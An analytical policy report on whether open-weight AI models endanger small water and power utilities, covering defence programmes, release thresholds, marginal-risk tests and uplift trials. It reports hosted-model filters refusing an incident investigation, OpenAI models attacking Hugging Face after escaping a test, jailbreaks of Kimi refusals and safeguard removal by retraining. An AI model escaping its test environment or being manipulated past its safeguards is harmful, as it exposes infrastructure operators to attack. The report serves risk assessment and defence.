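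The Community Cyber Resilience Foundation has a clearer target of helping up to 500 water, electricity and gas utilities in its first phase. Its founders, Accenture, Dragos and SANS Institute (2026), announced about $10 million in initial funding and services. That averages about $20,000 per utility, a meaningful sum for a town like Braham. Participants get monitoring software, hardware, training and help with installation. But more than 50,000 utilities have revenue below the foundation's $100 million limit, so the first phase can reach at most 1% of them. At 500 a year, reaching them all would take a century. The foundation builds on an earlier Dragos programme that serves more than 100 utilities.

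Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, launched on 8 October, works through suppliers. Hitachi, a founding partner, says system integrators and security companies will build Claude into the products and services they sell to operators. This could reach more plants than training one utility at a time, because one supplier may look after hundreds of sites, but it will do little for a town whose contractor doesn't take part. Anthropic has separately offered state and local governments up to $15 million in credits, with a limit of $100,000 for smaller governments, according to StateScoop. That would cover 150 governments at the $100,000 limit. The credits are for using Claude, so they don't pay for someone to replace a controller.

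According to S&P Global, a US executive order of 2 June created a channel for infrastructure operators, the government and frontier AI companies to work together to patch flaws before attackers exploit them. The order also directed agencies to help local utilities, rural hospitals and community banks get AI security tools.

All this help depends on utilities asking for it, and a utility that doesn't know its controller is on the internet has little reason to ask. Binding rules would reach more utilities. In August the American Water Works Association (AWWA, 2026) repeated its call for nationwide minimum cybersecurity requirements, though it warned against identical rules for systems of very different sizes. According to an AWWA article on its letter to Congress, the association supports a bill to create an independent body that would write the requirements under EPA oversight. Even if Congress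 passed the bill immediately, the body would have to write the requirements before any utility had to follow them.

The announcements mostly report funding, partners and the number of places involved, which measure effort. The number of controllers taken off the internet or patches installed would show whether that effort was making anyone safer.

### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

Supporters of open-weight models say that restricting them could slow this work. The best-known statement of this view is Nvidia's letter of 24 July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), whose 25 initial signatories included CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Meta and Microsoft. The signatories accept that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparably capable models to detect,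 simulate and respond to attacks. They also argue that wide access lets many teams find and repair flaws, while dependence on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

Many of the signatories have a commercial interest in the outcome. Nvidia sells the processors that people use to run open-weight models, and several other signatories build products around those models. Amodei has the opposite interest, because Anthropic sells access to closed models.

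In his reply on Anthropic's website, Amodei agreed that open-weight models without dangerous abilities are a public good and said he did not want to ban them. A ban on American companies using Chinese models would not stop criminals from using them. He rejected the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and called for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. He thought the tests should show whether open-weight models pose extra risk and whether developers can reduce it.

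Amodei gave biology as an example of a field that might favour attackers. A capable model might quickly help someone make a dangerous virus, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years. He did not apply this reasoning to industrial systems, but they have the same imbalance, since an attack may take hours and repairs may take months.

### Hugging Face's investigation

The best evidence for the signatories comes from one of them, Hugging Face. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an intruder entered through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend in July. The company's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion, and its investigators then had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions.

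Hugging Face's team first sent the log to commercially hosted frontier models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The providers' filters blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and used it to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log from reaching another company.

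In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), the former White House AI adviser David Sacks responds to the case by arguing that American models shouldn't refuse tasks that Chinese models perform. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, says they let defenders work without asking permission. In a report more restrained than either comment, Hugging Face wrote that the incident was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a capable private model ready before an attack.

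The case gives weaker support to the claim that defenders need models of comparable ability. The attackers were GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased OpenAI model, running without their usual filters in a test that went wrong. GLM-5.2 was far behind GPT-5.6 Sol at carrying out attacks but good enough to analyse one. Hugging Face needed a model that would read the log and could run in-house. An older open-weight model might have worked as well, so the case is weak evidence on whether defenders need each new release.

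Developers of closed models can also reduce the refusals. In October Anthropic expanded its programme for verified security professionals, which now has three levels of access. The first, Defense Access, covers incident investigation and malware analysis, and infrastructure operators may qualify. Anthropic aims to answer applications within a few days, which is too slow for anyone who waits until an attack to apply.

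Anthropic tested the levels with Claude Opus 5.5 on Irregular's multistage attack scenarios:

| Access | Attempts blocked at some point | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No special access | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access, for authorised attack testing | 0 of 50 | 34 |

The filters were meant to block most attacks at the Defense level, so the test doesn't show how often they would still interrupt an investigator who was only reading logs. The programme also generally requires Anthropic to keep data to check for misuse, which may deter a company whose logs contain stolen passwords. Anthropic plans to let eligible companies store the data in cloud systems they control.

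Siddharth Yadav of the think tank ORF Middle East raises a more basic objection, that nobody can list the next victims in advance. Hugging Face did not fit Glasswing's categories when OpenAI's models attacked it, and a hospital in Nairobi or Jakarta probably cannot join such a programme. He argues that most countries will have to build their defences on open models. His argument is strong for organisations with capable staff but no access to the best closed models. It applies less to small American utilities, which mainly lack staff and money.

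### Finding and fixing industrial flaws

Hugging Face controlled everything it had to repair, so it fixed the flaw, revoked the credentials and rebuilt the affected machines itself. A waterworks could use a model for some of the same investigative work, such as comparing the program on a controller with a saved copy to find what an intruder had changed. But even with a better model, it would still have to wait for the next maintenance shutdown to repair a flaw in the controller.

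In another invented example, an attacker needs 30 days to find and exploit a weakness. A defender finds the same weakness in 10 days, then needs one day to change a password or 180 days to get a patch onto a controller. A new model makes finding and exploiting weaknesses ten times faster for both sides but doesn't change the repair times.

| | Attack ready | Password changed | Controller patched |
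|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side has the model | Day 30 | Day 11 | Day 190 |
| Both get it on the same day | Day 3 | Day 2 | Day 181 |

The defender who only has to change a password finishes before the attacker is ready, with or without the model. The defender who must patch a controller finishes nine days sooner with the model, but the attacker is ready 27 days sooner, so the vulnerable period grows from 160 days to 178. In this example, equal access helps the attacker more when the defender's delay comes mainly from the repair.

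An open release gives both sides the model on the same day, while restricted early access lets defenders start first. A head start can't stop the attacker in this example, who needs only 30 days without a model. It matters more against a less skilled attacker who can't find or exploit the weakness without one. If that attacker gets an equally capable open-weight model four months (120 days) after the defender starts, and needs three days with it, the attack is ready on day 123 and the controller is vulnerable for 58 days. If the lag is seven months (210 days), the patch is in place about a month before the attack is ready. The lag can therefore protect industrial systems from attackers who depend on a model, but only if controller manufacturers get early access and attackers don't learn about the flaw from the patch.

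A defender who can't patch may still be able to block an attack some other way, and a model could help a great deal with this. Victor Wieczorek of the security company GuidePoint told Alspach that a city might depend on a device of which only a dozen exist. Security companies could never afford to develop protection for so few customers, but AI agents could make it practical. A model might write a filter that stops dangerous commands from reaching an old controller. This would be much faster than waiting for a patch, and an open-weight model could do it without sending details of the plant to anyone.

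The same change in cost helps attackers. Wieczorek says an attack on equipment that exists in only one place can now be worthwhile because preparing it may take "$3 and three minutes" with a language model. His figures are illustrative, and the Forescout experiment took days and cost far more. Doc McConnell, a former CISA official now at the security vendor Finite State, expects AI mainly to increase the pace and volume of ordinary attacks. That would let attackers target more utilities even if they learned nothing new.

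Wieczorek also points out that someone has to take responsibility for interfering with a physical process. A filter that blocks the wrong command could stop a pump, so an engineer would have to test it before trusting it. A large power company has engineers who can do this, but Braham might not. It could pay a contractor to run an open-weight model, but the contractor would probably change the passwords first.

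The signatories' claim is therefore strongest for investigating attacks and building custom protections, at organisations with the staff to do this work. Amodei's doubts are better founded for flaws in controllers, especially at small utilities. His proposed tests would help, but measuring only what a model can do would not show whether attackers or defenders gain. Testers would also have to ask manufacturers and operators how long they need to repair the flaws the model finds.

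How quickly utilities can secure their systems would affect how much a delay before release could achieve. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks, which was long enough for a utility to change its passwords but far too short for most to patch their controllers. Amodei acknowledges that testing would have to be global to work. Unless Chinese developers cooperated, American utilities could not count on any delay.

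## What evidence would show that the threshold has been crossed

Pre-release tests of the kind Amodei wants need a threshold for danger, and so does any claim that open-weight models are, or are not yet, dangerous to infrastructure. A single threshold can't cover every case, because a novice trying to stop one town's pumps needs far less capability than a state trying to leave a region without power for weeks. Developers have published several thresholds for hacking ability, but most of them rely on safeguards that no longer apply once a developer publishes the weights.

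### Different attackers and different harms

The table shows what a model would have to contribute for each of three kinds of attacker to cause each of three levels of harm. The attackers are a novice with ordinary computer skills, a criminal group that has experienced intruders but no industrial engineer, and a state team that has both. The levels of harm are a brief outage that staff repair within hours, damage to equipment that takes weeks to replace, and a regional failure that cuts off many communities for weeks.

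| Attacker | Brief outage | Damaged equipment | Lasting regional failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Finding an exposed controller and the right commands | Nearly all the skill, including knowledge of the process | The whole attack, at many sites |
| Criminal group | Little at exposed sites, more at defended ones | Knowledge of the process | Process knowledge for many sites and a way past defenders |
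| State team | Almost nothing | Faster study of each plant | Enough speed to prepare many sites at once |

Attackers crossed some of these thresholds long before useful models existed. Russian attackers caused blackouts in Ukraine from 2015, so no model release can give state teams that ability for the first time, though a model can make such attacks cheaper and more frequent. The first threshold that attackers would cross because of an open-weight model is probably a novice causing a brief outage, since a novice would depend on the model for almost everything and a brief outage is the easiest harm to cause.

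People who argue about "the threshold" often have different parts of this table in mind. Lambert and Meserole, for example, could both be right. Lambert's remark that a Mythos-class model would not make every teenager dangerous is about novices. Meserole's point that automation makes small operators worth attacking is about skilled groups and large numbers of small outages.

The harms also compound when many attacks happen at once. If a hundred utilities lose their pumps on the same weekend, they may all need the same few contractors, and outages that would each have lasted two hours could last for days.

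### Published thresholds

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High cyber level if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". The Critical level, which OpenAI has assigned to both Astra models, concerns only attacks on "hardened real-world critical systems" and other hardened targets.

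These levels are a poor fit for small utilities. A waterworks that still uses its default password is not a hardened target, and an attacker can get in without a software flaw. OpenAI also wrote the levels with very large harms in mind, defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. By comparison, the closure of Jaguar Land Rover's factories cost about $2.5 billion.

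OpenAI's testing rules suit a model that can't be withdrawn once its weights are published, but its safeguards suit such a model much less well. OpenAI treats publishing the weights as a change that can require a new assessment, and it expects testers to retrain a model whose weights it plans to release. Before it sells access to a High model, it must show that safeguards reduce the risk enough, for example through refusals that withstand tricks, monitoring that catches misuse, or access only for trusted customers. Publishing the weights ends monitoring and access limits, and trained refusals rarely survive it. Applied literally, the requirement for a High model would therefore stop OpenAI from publishing its weights. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes controls that include sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring, all of which depend on the company running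 the model itself.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, calls the High level vague and says that a model might greatly help human attackers before it automates anything. It also treats cyber misuse of a hosted model as relatively low-stakes, because small cases will probably appear before large ones, and the developer can then withdraw the model. By the same reasoning, misuse of an open-weight model is higher-stakes, because the developer can't withdraw it when small cases appear.

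OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* defines cyber risk to include large attacks on critical systems and "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". This wording fits open release better, because a free model can lower those barriers without being more capable than earlier models.

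The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that Meserole heads, compared the thresholds of its six member companies. Most include, in some form, both significant help to people with little expertise and attacks that a model carries out from start to finish without human help. The companies pay less attention to highly skilled groups, although the forum thinks these may be able to do the greatest harm. Only Microsoft's threshold mentions critical infrastructure, and none of the six mentions control of a physical process.

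The forum also advises developers to write detailed threat scenarios that specify the attacker, the flaws and methods used, the "kill chain stages" (steps in the attack) involved, and the likely damage. A scenario for a town like Braham might involve a criminal group with no industrial engineer, a remote-access program with a weak password, and two days without automatic pumping. Such scenarios work for open-weight models if they assume that the attacker has removed the model's refusals and that no provider is monitoring its use. But scenarios don't establish how much help is too much, and the forum acknowledges that developers haven't agreed on what "significant" uplift means.

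According to The Indian Express, Moonshot's stated aim is not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Of the published thresholds, this is the least suitable for an irreversible release. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra raised the level of capability that Moonshot could publish under this rule, even though waterworks were no safer than before. The rule also does not distinguish between a closed model with filters and monitoring and an equally capable model without them.

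Z.ai has endorsed a stricter approach in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), whose contributors work for Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. The framework argues that an open-weight model should count as crossing a threshold at a lower level of ability than a closed one. It considers where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what a well-resourced attacker could make it do by retraining it, and how well society can withstand the harm. A model that is too dangerous to publish in 2026 could therefore become acceptable once utilities have taken their controllers off the internet.

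Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer may freely publish the weights of a green model, meaning one whose risk stays acceptable even after someone removes its safeguards. A yellow model calls for a staged or restricted release, and a red model should not be released. This is the best fit of the published schemes because it accounts for what happens to a model after publication. However, it relies on overall judgement, so two developers could put the same model in different zones. It also prescribes lighter measures for models much less capable than the best closed models, so it has the same weakness as Moonshot's rule.

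### The marginal-risk test

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives a six-step test for how much an open model adds to existing risk. This section applies the test to GLM-5.3 and a small waterworks.

1. Identify the threat, including the attackers, their resources and their method. In this case a criminal group with no industrial engineer wants to extort money from a town by stopping its pumps.
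2. Establish the existing risk without open models. If the controller accepts commands from the internet, the risk is already high, as the attacks on water systems in July showed. It is lower if the controller sits behind a separate office network, because the group must cross that network and then work out the equipment.
3. Establish the existing defences. The town can run its pumps by hand, and automatic shutdowns may limit the damage, but it probably has nobody watching its network at night.
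4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. GLM-5.3 adds little against the exposed controller, because the manufacturer's own software is enough to give it orders. It could add more against the separated one, since it completed some of Irregular's multistage attacks. Nobody has published a test of it on industrial equipment.
5. Ask how easily the town could defend itself against the new risk. A new password or a VPN would protect an exposed controller within days or weeks. Separating networks and replacing old controllers can take years.
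6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. This analysis assumes that a lack of skill has held the group back, and not fear of arrest.

The test's result for the same model and the same town depends on how the controller is connected. The marginal risk is low if the controller is on the internet, but only because the town was already in danger, and it is unknown if the controller is well separated from the internet.

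The answer also depends on what the open model is compared with. Kapoor and colleagues allow several comparisons, including one with a closed model that people use through a service. They warn against assuming that closed models are safe, because people get around their safeguards too. If the group could get the same help from a closed model with a stolen account, GLM-5.3 would mainly add privacy and a lower price.

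Their 2024 example is software that finds flaws automatically. They judged that open models added little risk, partly because they knew of no case in which attackers had successfully used an open model to find flaws. They also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them. Open-weight models have since become far better at this work, and the assumption about investment never fit a utility with one part-time technician. Someone repeating the analysis for small utilities in December 2026 could not simply adopt the 2024 conclusion.

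Kapoor and colleagues also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. An incomplete analysis shows neither that open models add risk nor that they are safe. They say the test can't settle a release decision by itself because it doesn't account for the benefits of release or for unforeseen dangers.

### When every release is a small step

When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it used this kind of comparison to conclude that the model was not substantially more dangerous than other available models. Özcan and colleagues objected at the time that this standard was "a moving target". If every developer compares its model only with the last one released, each release can pass while the total risk keeps growing. Tse and colleagues give the same warning and advise developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

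An invented example shows how quickly small increases add up. A novice with the tools of 2021 succeeds in 4% of attacks on small utilities. Each new open-weight model raises the success rate by a quarter of its previous value, and regulators permit any release that raises it by less than a third. They therefore permit every release, and after eight of them the novice succeeds in about 24% of attacks, six times the original rate.

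Defenders of the test can reply that a developer controls only its own release. If people can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one protects hardly anybody and deprives users of its benefits. This is a good answer for one company deciding about one model, but it doesn't help decide how far the whole series of releases should go.

Showing that the threshold has been crossed requires a fixed starting point. OpenAI uses one when it decides which dangers to track. It counts only harms that attackers could not have caused with existing tools, such as those of 2021. In the invented example, regulators might forbid any release that raises the novice's success rate above 12%. The fifth model would break that rule by raising the rate to 12.2%.

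A fixed limit only works if every developer observes it, since holding back a model adds little safety if a competitor publishes a similar one. Under OpenAI's framework, if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer. One open release could therefore lead to weaker controls on closed models as well.

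### Six indicators

The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to use several kinds of evidence to judge whether a threshold has been crossed, because one test is unlikely to be conclusive. The table lists six indicators for open-weight models and attacks on infrastructure. The marks in the second column are illustrative.

| Indicator | What would count | Reading in December 2026 | Likely errors |
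|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable completion of an undefended range | An open-weight model finishes 18 of 20 runs on each of two unfamiliar ranges | Not met: Kimi K3 finished "The Last Ones" in 1 of 10 runs | Too high if testers plant a route to the goal; too low if the model has poor tools |
| Success on a hardened range with active defenders | An open-weight model reaches its goal in most runs before defenders shut it out | No published test: Zero Energy, which closed models solved, had no defenders | Defenders in a test may be more alert than real ones; one network reveals little about others |
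| Control of a physical process on a test bed | An open-weight model pushes a level, pressure or temperature past its safe limit on real equipment, without expert help | Not shown: closed models moved a robotic arm, while open-weight ones operated simulated substation devices | Plants differ; testers may leave out safety devices or supply tools that attackers lack |
| Controlled trial of attackers | People with an open-weight model do much better at industrial tasks than people without AI | No trial found that covers OT | Small groups, outdated models, and volunteers who differ from criminals |
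| Attributed incident with physical effects | Investigators show which step an open-weight model performed and that the attackers needed its help | None | Private use leaves few traces; AI-written code may have made no difference |
| Exploitation that regularly outruns patching | Over a year, attacks on most newly announced industrial flaws begin before half the plants have patched | No regular count: GLM-5.3 built a browser attack from published fixes | Skilled people can do this without AI; the count misses attacks that use default passwords |

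The mark for undefended ranges is strict because a few runs give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. A model that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs could have a true rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. With 18 successes in 20, the true rate is probably at least 68%. An attacker targeting hundreds of utilities could use a much less reliable model, so a model's failure to meet this mark is less reassuring for the whole country than for one town.

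Active defenders matter most for large companies. A big power company has staff who watch its network, and a model that can't avoid them is unlikely to help a criminal group cause a regional failure. Many small utilities have no such staff, so a model that fails every run against defenders could still be a danger to Braham.

Researchers using a test bed should measure the physical process. CritBench simulated its breakers, so it could not show what would happen to a power grid. A small rig with a real tank, pump and controller would show whether the water overflowed. Researchers could leave the safety devices connected and run the task with both general and purpose-built tools, since better tools made a big difference to the open-weight models in CritBench.

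To show that attackers are outpacing patches, researchers would need to count how often attackers exploit flaws before they are patched, across many flaws. A single fast exploit shows only that this sometimes happens, as it did before AI. To link a faster pace to open-weight models, researchers would also need evidence that attackers had used those models.

### Trials with people

Cyber ranges show what a model does alone. The most direct way to find out whether a model helps novices is a human uplift study, which Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe as a randomised controlled trial or similar experiment.

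AISI commissioned a study from RAND, an American research organisation. According to RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 157 people took part between September 2025 and January 2026, half with AI tools. They attempted tasks in network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that participants generally struggled even with AI. The improvement from using AI was not statistically significant, and AI users almost never succeeded at the harder tasks.

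The listed tasks did not include operational technology, and no published trial appears to have compared how people perform on industrial equipment with and without AI. So nobody has an experimental estimate of how much any model, open or closed, helps a beginner attack a waterworks.

The RAND result is also compatible with some real uplift. In a hypothetical trial where 4 of 78 people complete a hard task without AI and 9 of 79 complete it with AI, the success rate more than doubles, from 5% to 11%, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. A trial of this size therefore provides little evidence about whether AI helps with tasks that almost everybody fails.

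The models in the trial soon became outdated. Sperisen and colleagues later compared AI agents with humans and concluded that the AI models of April 2026 make hacking skills much more widely available than those of 2025 did. This is plausible, because a novice doesn't have to understand an agent's advice if the agent does the work. But the comparison is a different kind of evidence from a trial, since a person directing an agent may correct its mistakes or add new ones.

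A trial for infrastructure would need at least three groups: people without AI, people with an older open-weight model, and people with the new one. In the invented case used earlier, 10% of attackers reach a plant's controllers unaided, 22% with the older model and 25% with the new one. Researchers would need about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the new model's 15-point uplift over no AI at the usual 5% significance level. They would need about 3,100 in each to detect its three-point advantage over the older model.

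Nobody is likely to run a trial of that size for every release. The marginal risk of one release will often be too small to measure, even when a trial with a few hundred volunteers could detect the risk that has built up over several releases. This is a practical reason to use a fixed baseline, in addition to the worry about small steps.

Volunteers may also give up after an afternoon, while criminals can spend weeks on a profitable target. But volunteers know that nobody will arrest them, and the researchers have already chosen the target and explained the goal.

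The RAND trial took about five months, so developers can't wait for a new one before every release. Researchers could run one occasionally to check the faster range tests. Range scores overstate the danger to small utilities if people with a high-scoring model do no better than people without AI, and understate it if people do much better with a model that scores poorly by itself.

### Evidence before and after harm

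Range tests, test beds and trials can give a warning before anyone attacks a real utility. An attributed incident only confirms that the harm has happened. Patching speed is less clear as an early warning, because it depends on counting flaws that attackers are already exploiting. If attackers start with office software, though, the count could give operators of industrial equipment a timely warning.

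The developer of a closed model can learn from early misuse and respond by adding filters or withdrawing the model. After an open release, even a perfectly documented incident can inform only later release decisions. A decision to publish weights therefore has to rest on evidence gathered before any harm, even though that evidence is flawed. Tse and colleagues consider it necessary to test how dangerous a model becomes after hostile retraining, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Neither of the main government testers has published such a test of the open-weight models of 2026.

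Early evidence will sometimes overstate the danger. For example, a model tested on a simulated network with no defenses can look more dangerous than it is. If the developer holds it back for that reason, hospitals and security teams go without a useful tool. The developer can correct that mistake by publishing the weights later, but nobody can recall the weights of a dangerous model once they are published. That makes it reasonable to demand stronger evidence for publishing a model than for delaying it. Delay still does harm, though, and a developer who keeps asking for one more test is in effect refusing to publish.

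Staged release gives developers some time to learn while they can still change course. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.ai first let selected security partners test GLM-5.3, then opened access through its service, and finally published the weights. Two weeks is long enough for range tests and perhaps a short session on a test bed, but much too short for a trial.

### Results that would count against the argument

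The argument is that dangerous open-weight models are still to come and will arrive before infrastructure is ready. Either of two findings would show that they are already here and that utilities have entered the exposed period. A trial could show that novices with GLM-5.3 can stop the pumps on a test bed several times as often as novices without it, or investigators could find evidence on a server that July's attackers depended on an open-weight model.

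Other results would make the danger look more distant. If no open-weight model had solved Zero Energy by the end of 2027, the lag behind GPT-6 Astra would be more than twice AISI's upper estimate of seven months. If open-weight models kept improving on simulated office networks but made no progress on test beds, that would suggest that knowledge of the physical process is a lasting obstacle and that general hacking scores are a poor guide to the danger to pumps and breakers.

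The premise about safeguards would fail if a developer found a safeguard that survived publication of the model's weights. The best evidence would be that outsiders with the weights, a large budget and permission to retrain the model could not restore its hacking ability. In his July statement on Anthropic's website, Amodei mentioned research by AE Studio and Anthropic on modular training as a possible way to make open-weight models safer. Tse and colleagues report that models trained from the start on filtered data resist hostile retraining far better than models that developers alter afterwards, but that an attacker can still supply the missing information while the model is running. A high refusal rate on direct requests would not be enough, since Kimi K3.1 Pro had one and a few lines of text bypassed its refusals.

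Repeated counts of exposed equipment could disprove the premise that hardening is slow, at least for the weakest targets. Securin counted 791 exposed controllers in November. If it repeated the count in spring 2027 and found only 50, utilities would have removed most of that exposure at about the time an open-weight model might match Astra. Securin would have to check that the missing controllers were behind a login and had not just changed address. The count would also not cover old controllers inside office networks, which might still be unpatched.
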